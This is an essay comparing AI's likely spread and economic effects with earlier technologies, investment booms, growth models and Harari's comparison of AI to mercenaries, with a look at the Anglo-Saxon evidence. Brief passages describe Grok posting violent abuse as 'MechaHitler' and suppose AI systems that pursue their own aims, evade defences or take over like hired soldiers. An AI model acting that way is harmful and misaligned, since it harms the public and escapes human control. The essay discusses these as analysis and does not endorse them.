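In a February 1995 *Newsweek* article, the astronomer Clifford Stoll dismissed online shopping, online newspapers and virtual communities. He knew the internet well, having once tracked a hacker through early computer networks, and much of his description was accurate. He complained that there was no trustworthy way to send money and that a search for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar had produced many unsorted files. Amazon sold its first books to the public that July, and other companies soon built better search engines and safer ways to pay.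 Stoll had treated these problems as permanent, though engineers could fix them.

In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrongly predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He was attacking Metcalfe's law, the idea that a network's value grows with the number of possible connections. A network of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 people have 45 pairs and 100 people have 4,950. Krugman objected that most people have nothing to say to each other. Odlyzko and two colleagues later agreed that the law exaggerates, and proposed that value grows roughly as n log n, far more slowly than the number of pairs. Even under that formula, a network's value per person rises as it grows. Krugman had found a real flaw in the enthusiasts' argument, but it did not show that the internet would matter little.

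Other people lost fortunes by expecting too much too soon. In 1999 the online grocer Webvan ordered about $1 billion worth of automated warehouses for 26 American cities, and it went bankrupt two years later. Ordering groceries online eventually became common, so whether a forecast looks foolish depends partly on when you judge it. Stoll's doubts about online shopping still looked fairly sound in 2000, when 1% of retail sales were online, while Webvan's investors were wrong for at least a decade.

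People who expect AI to spread fast often quote the wrong predictions of Stoll and Krugman. Such famous mistakes are weak evidence of how often sceptics are wrong, because hardly anyone remembers the sceptics who were right about a technology that failed.

### Computers and the productivity paradox

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a remark known as the Solow paradox. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) applies it to AI, whose contribution to productivity he calls modest so far.

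Simple accounting explains part of the paradox. When firms give workers more of some kind of equipment, the direct effect on output per hour is approximately

contribution to growth = s × g

Here s is the share of national income that the equipment earns, and g is the yearly growth of that equipment per hour worked. If computers earn 1% of national income and their quantity grows by 20% a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth. An office can have a computer on every desk while s is still small, because buildings, vehicles and older machines earn much more of national income. Steam's effect came late for a similar reason, according to Kishtainy, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the British economy.

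In the United States, the computer's effect eventually appeared in productivity figures. Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s. The McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, found that six industries had produced nearly all of that acceleration. One was retailing, where Walmart combined computers with larger stores and a different way of running warehouses, and its competitors had to copy it.

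The revival in productivity growth fits the view that gains come only after complementary changes, but it gives less support to the comparison with the internet. It began in about 1995, when only one American adult in seven was online, so computers that firms had been buying since the 1970s must account for most of the growth in its early years. It also ended after about a decade. From 2005 to 2019, productivity growth was back near 1.5% a year, even though many more people were online and nearly all of them used the internet more.

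Kishtainy notes that information technology raised productivity faster, and by more, than early steam had, and he suggests that AI might be faster again. Counting from the microprocessor's appearance in 1971, computers took about 24 years to clearly accelerate productivity growth, compared with roughly a century for steam and nearly 40 years for electric power. These delays get shorter, but three cases with loosely chosen starting dates are a weak basis for a trend. Even a 15-year delay for AI, measured from the release of ChatGPT, would put its effect in 2037.

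### Perez's waves and the railways

The S-curve describes one technology at a time and leaves out investors. The economist Carlota Perez includes them in her model. *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides the period since 1771 into five waves of about half a century each. Each wave begins with an installation period, in which speculators fund new infrastructure and many competing firms until share prices bear little relation to income. A crash follows, and then a turning point in which governments change the rules for finance and business. In the deployment period, industrial firms replace financiers as the main decision-makers, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy.

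| Wave | Starting event | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton | Arkwright's mill at Cromford, 1771 | 1793–97 |
| Steam and railways | Test of the *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | 1848–50 |
| Steel and electricity | Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh, 1875 | 1893–95 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | 1929–43 (United States) |
| Computers and telecoms | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | from 2001 |

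British railways fit the model well. Share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, and in 1846 Parliament passed more than 250 acts for new lines. By 1850 shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value, and companies never built a large part of what Parliament had approved. But Britain's network had grown from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000, and it kept carrying passengers and freight whether or not the original shareholders made money.

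Odlyzko later studied this episode too, and argues that investors could have seen the losses coming, because public figures on traffic and fares showed that demand would not produce the profits they expected. He says belief in a revolutionary technology led people to ignore fairly simple calculations for several years. They were right, however, that railways would transform the country.

The model accounts for several things that a single adoption curve leaves out. Technologies arrive in clusters and depend on each other. Telegraph wires were strung beside the railways and helped to run them, and the web needed cheap computers and telephone lines. Investors can fund infrastructure years before customers would have paid for it. The model also implies a delay between the spending and the wider benefits.

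The dates in Perez's model are much less useful for forecasting. Perez argued in 2024 that AI is a development within the wave that began in 1971, not the start of a new one. In that case, the speculative phase should have ended more than 20 years ago, and the present boom is hard to place in the model. If a new wave began with ChatGPT in 2022, the 18- to 30-year intervals in her table put the turning point between 2040 and 2052, so a crash in the next year or two would be far too early. Someone who wants to fit the present boom into the model can choose the starting date after seeing what happens.

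Electrification is also hard to place in a single wave. Perez puts electricity in the wave that started in 1875 and ended around 1918, but American factories had their productivity surge after 1919, in the wave she names after oil and cars. Historians can defend either grouping, but a forecaster has to choose which wave the present belongs to, and which part of it.

### A wave that nobody can stop

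Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later joined Microsoft, uses the word differently in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. He defines a wave as a group of technologies that arrive together around one or more general-purpose technologies, and says the coming one consists mainly of AI and synthetic biology. He argues that useful technologies get cheaper, demand for them grows, and they spread almost everywhere, even when rulers or guilds try to stop them. He treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception. He calls for containment, meaning the ability to control or stop a technology, but thinks history gives little reason to expect it to succeed.

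Perez's waves have no such momentum. She argues that the turning point can last two years or more than a decade, depending on what governments do, and that deployment may spread the gains widely or narrowly. People who agree that AI is a wave can therefore still disagree about whether anyone can steer it.

The record also looks more uniform than it was because lists of waves seldom include technologies that failed to spread. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. American utilities cancelled orders for more than a hundred nuclear reactors as costs rose and public opposition grew. AI had its own failed boom in the 1980s, when companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that followed rules written by specialists. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987.

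American voters have recently tried to slow the AI boom. In the November 2026 elections they approved dozens of local measures that can limit new data centres, according to a Reuters count that the German report cites. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reports that the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, fell 4.4% afterwards. The measures may only move construction elsewhere, but investors evidently thought voters could affect how fast the technology spreads.

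### Is AI investment a bubble?

A boom is a bubble if prices and spending depend on future income that never arrives, so nobody can prove that a boom is a bubble until the income is due. The size of the AI boom and the way companies pay for it can still be compared with those of earlier booms.

Even the comparison of size is disputed. Bank of America's researchers, cited in *Größer als der 70er-Ölboom*, calculate that AI investment in the United States has risen by 1.2% of GDP since the start of 2020. That is a larger rise than in the 1970s oil boom over a period of the same length, but smaller than the 1.5% rise in the 1990s technology boom. SBI Funds Management, an Indian investment firm cited in the NDTV Profit article, instead ranks AI above the dot-com boom. It puts AI spending at 3.6% of American GDP a year, against 1.1% in the dot-com boom and 2.2% in the nineteenth-century railway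 boom.

Bank of America counts the increase in spending so far, while SBI averages the level of spending from 2025 to 2032, most of which is projected. SBI's figure assumes that the boom will continue, so it can't show whether it will. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. If they spent it all in the United States, that would be a little over 2% of American GDP, close to SBI's figure for the railways.

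The strongest reason to reject the comparison with 2000 used to be that very profitable companies were paying for the data centres out of their own earnings, but this is now much less true. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after investment) in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they had minus $45.2 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Of the four large spenders, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow.

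The companies are borrowing to cover the gap. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports a European Central Bank (ECB) estimate that the largest data-centre operators have issued more than $200 billion of bonds on the American market this year. The bank also puts big technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments, which ordinary measures of debt leave out, at more than $4 trillion. The article adds that money raised in American stock market flotations, as a share of GDP, is on course to pass the dot-com peak. The bank compares the rapid shift to borrowing with both the dot-com and the American mortgage booms, but does not call AI a bubble.

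Vendor financing has also returned. Onwurah cites Anthropic, which rents computing power based on Nvidia's chips from a company in which Nvidia is a large investor. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and also sells it cloud services. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular arrangements make it hard to tell how much demand there really is.

In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. But most of that revenue is other companies' investment in AI, so it would be high in a bubble too, as Lucent's sales were in 1999. Cloud revenue is better evidence against a bubble because it comes from customers who rent the capacity. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue grew by 103% in a year to $30.7 billion for the quarter and Amazon's by 39% to $46 billion.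 Google says it has more demand than its data centres can meet, whereas in 2002 most of the fibre lay unused. However, some of the cloud customers are AI companies spending their investors' money.

Revenue from AI products is growing but is still small compared with the investment. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Onwurah estimates that AI companies will need more than $2.5 trillion a year by 2030 to justify their spending on infrastructure. OpenAI's revenue is about 2% of that. Her estimate depends on assumptions about profit margins and how long equipment lasts, but it is the kind of calculation that Odlyzko thinks railway investors should have done.

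Investors have become much more doubtful since October. By 25 November an index of chip makers had fallen more than 43% from its June record, and the Nasdaq-100, which tracks large Nasdaq-listed companies, was briefly 20% below its October high. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) also reports that bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, yielded almost 18%, a sign that lenders fear a default. Investors were also reacting to the elections, rising inflation, proposed tariffs and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership, so not all of this reflects a judgement on AI's returns. After another fall on 4 December the economist Joseph Brusuelas said, in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*, that the AI bubble was deflating, not bursting. The Nasdaq took two and a half years to reach its low after March 2000, so a few weeks of falling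 prices can't settle the matter.

If a crash comes, AI may not follow the internet's course afterwards. Fibre lasted for decades and cost little to run, so new owners could offer cheap capacity and use kept growing. AI's buildings and power connections would also survive a crash, but its chips become outdated within years, and the ECB points out that much of the AI debt will outlast the useful life of the chips it pays for. Every answer from a model also uses computing time and electricity. Companies that now sell AI services at a loss might have to raise prices or limit use, and people who used them only because they were cheap would probably use them less.

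## The case that AI breaks the pattern

Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories, and web companies needed cables, browsers and safe ways to take payment. Some writers think AI can skip much of this work because it runs on equipment people already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. They also expect AI to do some of the rebuilding itself one day. The AI Futures Project makes this case in its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Much of the reply depends on a forecast that AI will soon improve itself, but the first part is about how people use AI now, so we can check that part without accepting the forecast.

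### The boldest users

Narayanan and Kapoor use courts and hospitals to show that fear of mistakes delays the adoption of AI. The AI Futures Project answers that these are the most cautious users, and that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025, after an update that the Project says nobody had tested, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it offline, and millions of people then went back to asking it for facts.

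The Project thinks people can now adopt AI without their employers because the technology is general and somewhat humanlike. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold long meetings, pay the developer millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect the tool to its systems, and train its doctors. A doctor can consult a chatbot without anyone else's approval, and the Project says many people use chatbots against company policy.

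It supports this with surveys. In one, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In another, 62% of programmers already used AI to help write code. The Project wrote that all its figures were the lowest they would ever be.

It also argues that only a few adopters matter much: the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories are skilled users and face little regulation, so they can use each new model in their own research immediately. If that research produces far more capable systems, the laboratories could use them to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis,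 so their evidence doesn't cover the military part of the argument.

Bold users matter most where one person's decision affects many others. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, journalists noticed that the rates resembled what four popular chatbots proposed when asked for a tariff policy. The government denied using AI. If an official did take the formula from a chatbot, a single session affected most of world trade, even though hospitals were adopting AI slowly.

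The point is weaker where the work also depends on slower people or institutions. A lawyer who drafts with AI still has to wait for the court. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post describes still having to sign some documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the people involved began using email. The commenter suggests measuring diffusion more strictly, by how long AI agents take to control real processes once suitable agents exist. Millions of people could use chatbots every day before that happened.

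Rapid adoption doesn't guarantee any gain. The Project mentions a study in which AI made programmers slower, and includes the joke that if people adopt a harmful tool this fast, they will adopt a useful one even faster.

### How many doctors consult a chatbot?

The Project's most striking figure is that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It comes from a 2024 poll by the news site Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for physicians. One of the Project's members, a doctor near San Francisco, wrote that the figure felt about right, but a reader objected beneath the post that the poll covered only doctors who already used language models.

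The reader was right, because only physicians who reported using general-purpose language models could take part in the poll, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024). There were 107 participants, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024). The poll therefore found about 81 doctors who used some such model, not necessarily ChatGPT, for clinical decisions. They were 76% of the participants, and it doesn't follow that 76% of all physicians do the same.

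We can estimate the share among all doctors by multiplying the 76% by the share who use language models at all. *Physician Perspectives on Large Language Models in Health Care* reports that 64% of 306 physicians surveyed at two academic medical centres in mid-2024 used language models, which gives about 49%. This is probably too high, because the researchers recruited some participants through colleagues who had already taken part, and people who use AI tend to know others who do.

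A larger survey gives lower figures. For the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 1,692 American physicians answered questions in January and February 2026:

| Use of AI in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the listed uses | 48% | 72% |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

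The survey could miss some of the informal use that the AI Futures Project has in mind, because a doctor who sometimes asks a chatbot for advice may not count this as part of the practice. Even so, the share of doctors who rely on AI for clinical decisions looks closer to 17%, or 39% if looking up standards of care counts, than to 76%. The 17% and 39% figures are also from more than a year after the poll.

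The trend still supports the Project. The share using AI to summarise research tripled in two years, which is quick for a cautious profession. There is also some evidence that doctors adopt AI without waiting for their employers. Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* reports advice that hospital leaders should adopt the tools physicians already use. The most popular of these was OpenEvidence, a search tool for medical research, at 45%, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. This suggests that doctors preferred a product built for medicine.

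Institutions still affect how comfortable doctors are with AI. At the academic centre that provided its own language model, 49% of respondents were highly concerned about legal liability, compared with 67% at the centre that did not. In the American Medical Association's survey, 71% worried about patient privacy when they used tools from outside their institution, and 42% when the institution provided the tool. Doctors can start using AI without permission, but permission probably makes it easier to use for more serious work.

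### Converting factories in wartime

The AI Futures Project concedes that AI will meet more obstacles in industry, where someone has to build robots and refit factories. In Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the Project, defended a fast timetable against Narayanan. He agreed that AI was changing the economy slowly at the time, but he thought that superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task, could automate the whole economy in about a year instead of 20.

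His estimate starts from the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft. To compare typical organisations with the best ones, he guesses that SpaceX gets things done about five times as fast as Boeing. Superintelligent managers might be another three to five times faster than the best humans. The United States was at war for a little under four years, so at that speed a similar conversion would take nine to fifteen months.

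The wartime record shows that industry can change quickly. American factories built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and about 96,000 in 1944. But the government guaranteed the orders, rationed materials and banned the production of civilian cars, and the firms already had buildings, machine tools and skilled workers. The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war, because firms had to make unfamiliar goods in a hurry amid shortages. Automating the economy would require vast numbers of machines that nobody has built yet. The factor of three to five has no historical basis, and Kokotajlo said there was a lot of uncertainty in these numbers.

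Narayanan answered with a different example, the internet. It saved knowledge workers trips to the library to look up facts, but it did not make them ten times more productive, as some people had expected. Looking up facts was only one step among many, and the other steps then limited the pace. He thinks other steps will also limit a hospital that hires a much faster surgeon. Kokotajlo replied that people can sometimes get around bottlenecks, and that SpaceX faces them at every step and still outpaces Boeing.

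They also disagreed about whether governments would allow wartime conditions. Kokotajlo expects competition between the United States and China to push both governments into cutting regulation. Narayanan thinks governments have a choice, and worries that forecasts of a race will help cause one. Kokotajlo shares this worry, and called it his main concern about publishing *AI 2027*. A government that believes it is in a war may well suspend rules that would have delayed AI, so forecasts could affect the speed of AI's spread more than engineers' descriptions of electrification in 1900 could have affected its pace.

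### Growthers and base-raters

The AI Futures Project's historical analogy is early COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" saw infections multiplying in Wuhan and concluded that a global pandemic was likely. "Base-raters" accepted the growth curves but doubted the very bad outcomes, because most of the world usually doesn't change very quickly. Cowen took the base-raters seriously and cited Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, in which base rates often did better than experts. He did not say which school was right, though he was getting more worried.

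The Project sees Narayanan and Kapoor as base-raters. It criticizes people in early 2020 for treating a pandemic as speculative because some of the assumptions behind it were unproven. In its view, they should have seen that the conditions for a pandemic already existed, because a dangerous virus had spread too far to contain in a world closely connected by trade and travel.

This is a better argument than extending a line on a graph, because it gives the cause of the growth. Each infected person was infecting more than one other, and hardly anyone was immune, so growth was likely to continue until people changed their behaviour or many of them had caught the virus.

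The base-raters also had a choice of base rates. Health authorities had stopped SARS, a related virus, in 2003 after about 8,000 known cases. Someone who compared the new virus to SARS would have expected another brief scare. But by early March 2020, large outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea had made the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 a closer match. A base-rater who switched to that reference class could have agreed with the growthers that a pandemic was likely.

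The growthers were right that there would be a pandemic, but simple extrapolation was also a poor guide to its size after the first few weeks. The United States had about 100 confirmed cases when Cowen wrote. If they had doubled every three days, they would have exceeded the country's population in about 65 days, in early May. By then there were a little over a million confirmed cases, and although many infections went undetected, most Americans had not had the virus. People had stayed at home, and governments had closed schools and businesses.

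Extrapolation should therefore beat base rates when something known is driving the growth, the growth is still far from its limit, and nobody is likely to interfere. The growing quantity also has to be the one we care about. Every new infection was part of the harm people feared, but AI benchmark scores, chatbot users and spending on data centres can all rise quickly without a matching change in how firms work. Growth can also slow while people keep extrapolating the old rate, as they did with internet traffic in the late 1990s.

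The Project itself raises the objection that it picked COVID-19 because that alarm came true, and mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as one that came to nothing. It answers that people needn't believe every alarm, but should use the best tools they have, including expert judgement and common sense, and should not act as if they were safe just because a danger is deeply uncertain.

This is a convincing argument for taking precautions. A government that thought there was a 10% chance of a pandemic had good reason to buy masks. But it doesn't show that rapid change is probable. To show that, the Project would need to know how often similar growth has continued and how often it has stopped, and it can't learn that from a single success chosen in hindsight.

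### Two million years of economic growth

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson used a longer span of history to argue that growth could become much faster. He fitted estimates of world output over the past two million years with three growth modes, long periods in which the economy tended to double at a steady rate.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
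|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

In Hanson's model, the doubling time of the industrial economy approaches 6.3 years, a rate the real world economy has never sustained. If another growth mode follows and the speed-up is again between 144 and 246 times, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. At today's growth of about 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years, and the same speed-ups would cut that to one to two months, still faster than anything in history. Each mode had multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over, so Hanson thought a new one might begin within the next century, though he described the evidence for this as weak.

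Hanson argues from base rates, but most people who reason that way would reject his conclusion. Someone who looks at the past 150 years sees fairly steady growth and expects it to continue, whereas Hanson looks at a much longer period, in which steady growth has twice given way to far faster growth.

David Roodman, a researcher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate modes with one accelerating curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Without its random element, his model is

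dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

Y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how much faster the economy grows as it gets larger. If B is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If B is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if output is growing by 3% a year and B is 0.5, the next doubling takes about 20 years, the one after that 14, then 10, then 7. The times keep shrinking so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years, at which point the equation gives infinite output.

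The economist Michael Kremer published the usual explanation for such acceleration in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output allowed more people to survive. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children.

When Roodman fitted his model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, the median date for output to become infinite was 2047. He did not believe this would happen, since nothing physical can grow without limit. He took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than it looks, and could either accelerate sharply or collapse. Growth in recent decades has been slower than his model led him to expect, falling from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3%.

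Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked in 2021 whether AI could restart the loop. His report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as 30% a year or more. At that rate the economy would grow to about 14 times its size in a decade, compared with about 1.3 times at 3%. If AI could do nearly all human work, firms could spend their income on more AI workers, who would produce more output and more ideas, and population would no longer limit growth. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible. He also considered reasons it might not happen, including that a few tasks machines can't do might slow everything else, much as Narayanan argues about hospitals.

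Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined the historical evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found it weak. Nobody recorded world output in ancient times, so researchers estimate it mainly from population figures, which are themselves close to guesses. Estimates collected by the US Census Bureau range from 1 million to 10 million people in 10,000 BC, and from 170 million to 400 million in AD 1. Depending on which estimates we use, the population doubled every 1,160 to 2,450 years on average. Roodman's model also depends on whether growth sped up within that period, which requires more detailed data. Garfinkel argues that with data this poor, we can't tell a steady acceleration from long stretches of roughly constant growth with a couple of jumps.

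Even if the jumps are real, Hanson is extrapolating from only two of them. Their similar size could be a coincidence, and two cases give little idea of how much a third might differ. The number of growth modes is also partly a choice, since Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials fitted the data well too. Farming and industry had different causes, so there is no obvious reason why the next change should resemble either.

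The historical record supports a more modest version of the argument. Economic growth isn't fixed at 3% a year, and for most of history that rate would have seemed impossibly fast. But the record can't show that AI will speed up growth again, because that depends on whether AI can replace workers and researchers.

### Gradual change can still be fast

Output on Roodman's curve rises smoothly in every year until the final one, yet anyone living through the last few doublings would experience an upheaval. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in developing AI to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The Project agrees that there will be no such moment, and says its own model has no discontinuities. It compares the model to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski down. Calling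 a change gradual therefore doesn't establish how fast it will be unless someone also gives a rate.

The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from every earlier one. She takes slow adoption by institutions as evidence about the institutions, not the technology. She puts AI in a different reference class from electricity because earlier technologies helped people think or act, while AI does some of the thinking itself. She also objects to treating past false alarms as proof of continuity, since the same reasoning would rule out any change larger than those already seen.

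Chess is oliviahelens's example. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and claimed for years that they beat the strongest computers. By about 2013, she writes, the human partner no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people working with AI will keep up with AI alone, and she expects that claim to fail in the same way. In the Bankless debate, Narayanan had already rejected chess as a model for most work. He said chess players are limited by how much they can calculate, whereas writers are limited by their knowledge of the world and by disagreement over what good writing is.

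She concedes a good deal about speed in her essay. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. She disagrees with them mainly about how large the change will eventually be, so a reader could accept her whole case and still expect AI to take as long as electricity did.

### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) described the result that November in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen.

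They all broadly accept that, until "strong AGI" exists, AI is a normal technology and will spread fairly gradually, as industries come to trust it and build what they need to use it. Strong AGI means artificial general intelligence that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. They all expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

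This view of present-day AI is more cautious than the one in the AI Futures Project's reply, which called AI "profoundly abnormal" and cited current adoption as evidence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors do think, however, that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

The camps still disagree about whether strong AGI is coming soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience of the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI, two to four years later than their dates when they published *AI 2027* that April.

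Both camps expect the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. So slow adoption before then is poor evidence against the AI Futures Project, although people often cite it that way. Rapid adoption of chatbots is equally poor evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who already expect AI to be as important as the internet. Progress in automating AI research would be more informative, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect it to speed up everything else, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outside world to hold it back. Kapoor and colleagues said they were working together on measures that could show in advance which future is coming.

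## The case for comparing AI to invaders and hired soldiers

Most of the comparisons so far have been with things that people built and then decided whether to use. A tractor, for example, was used only if a farmer bought it, and it could not persuade hesitant farmers or seek out other buyers. Some writers think AI systems belong in a different reference class because they can pursue goals. These writers compare AI to immigrants, mercenaries and conquerors.

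If they are right, the pace of change no longer depends only on the people who adopt the technology. A hospital can put off buying software for ten years, but an AI with its own aims may spread where nobody wants it. It can also react to defences, so a measure that stopped it once may fail the next time. The people it harms may have brought it in themselves, because the strength that makes a force worth hiring also makes it dangerous.

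### Harari's immigrants and mercenaries

In *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2026) told the World Economic Forum's January meeting in Davos that AI is "not just another tool". He said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or commit murder, but AI is a knife that can decide for itself.

Harari predicted that every country would soon face an immigration crisis caused by millions of AI systems that travel at the speed of light and need no visas. They would bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers, but also the problems that some people attribute to human immigrants. They would take jobs, change the culture and might be disloyal. Harari was sure of this about AI, but not about all human immigrants. He expected most AI systems to be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China.

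He then asked the leaders in the audience whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons. He said that automated accounts had already acted as persons on social media for at least ten years, and that in another ten it would be too late to decide whether AI systems should do so in courts, churches and financial markets.

Harari compared AI to mercenaries in the discussion after the speech. In his story, the Britons were losing a war against the Picts and Scots, so their king, Vortigern, hired Anglo-Saxon warriors from across the North Sea. The warriors won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it for themselves. Harari said leaders understand this danger with human mercenaries but overlook it when they plan to have AI fight their wars.

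The immigrants and the mercenaries illustrate different dangers. An AI system loyal to a foreign company does what its maker wants, so the threat comes from the maker, and a country could reduce it by building its own systems. That would not help against a system that obeys nobody, which is the danger in the Vortigern story. So evidence that AI companies have too much power abroad is not evidence that their products will rebel.

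### What happened in Britain

Harari seems to have introduced the story as a myth. The earliest account is in *Concerning the Ruin of Britain*, a sixth-century attack by the monk Gildas on the sins of his fellow Britons. Rome had stopped governing Britain early in the fifth century. According to Gildas, a "proud tyrant" and his council then invited the Saxons to drive off raiders from the north, much as Rome had hired barbarian federates. Three ships landed in the east, and a larger force followed. The Saxons received monthly supplies, complained that these were too small, threatened to plunder the island and soon did so.

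Harari's version ends with the takeover, but Gildas goes on to describe a recovery. The surviving Britons rallied under Ambrosius Aurelianus. Each side won some battles until the siege of Mount Badon, where the Britons slaughtered their enemies. The translation dates the siege to 44 years after the Saxon landing. When Gildas wrote, the foreign wars had stopped, and he complained that the Britons had since become corrupt and were fighting each other. The Anglo-Saxons did not control most of what became England until about 600.

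Bede, in *The Ecclesiastical History of the English Nation*, dates the invitation to 449 and claims that the Saxons meant to enslave the country from the start. He finished the book in 731, nearly three centuries after the event, and took much of the story from Gildas, so the two are not independent sources. In later tradition, two brothers, Hengist and Horsa, led the first ships, but historians now generally consider them mythical. Even the king's name is uncertain in Gildas, the earliest source. One English version names him, but another, *De Excidio et Conquestu Britanniae*, has only "Proud Tyrant", which its editor explains as a pun on Vortigern.

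Cardwell, in *How Did the English Arrive in Britain?*, describes Bede's account as a straightforward tale of migration and conquest. From the 1960s, many archaeologists doubted it. They thought small bands of warriors had taken power and the local people had then adopted their language and customs. For a long time, genetics did not settle the matter. According to *A 3D basicranial shape-based assessment of local and continental northwest European ancestry*, a study of skulls from Anglo-Saxon cemeteries, earlier DNA work put the continental share of ancestry in England anywhere between 10% and 100%.

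*The Anglo-Saxon migration and the formation of the early English gene pool* (Gretzinger, Sayer and colleagues, 2022) provided much better evidence, using DNA from 460 medieval skeletons, 278 of them from England. People in the early medieval English sample got an average of 76% of their ancestry from the continental side of the North Sea, compared with about 1% in the Iron Age. Most of the sites were in the south and east, so the figure does not describe the whole of Britain.

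Too many people crossed the sea for a small band of warriors to explain the change, but the newcomers did not simply replace the Britons. At Hatherdene Close, a cemetery in Cambridgeshire, eight of the 17 people tested had only continental ancestry and three had little or none. Gretzinger and colleagues found no significant difference in ancestry between men and women, so the migrants were not mostly male soldiers. Men of mainly local ancestry were as likely to be buried with weapons as men of mainly continental ancestry, which is hard to reconcile with a foreign army ruling over disarmed natives.

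This evidence doesn't disprove the invitation, because bones can't show whether a king hired the first arrivals. A few shiploads of mercenaries may have come first, followed by a much larger migration. If so, Harari's analogy leaves out the migration, which accounted for most of the change in Britain.

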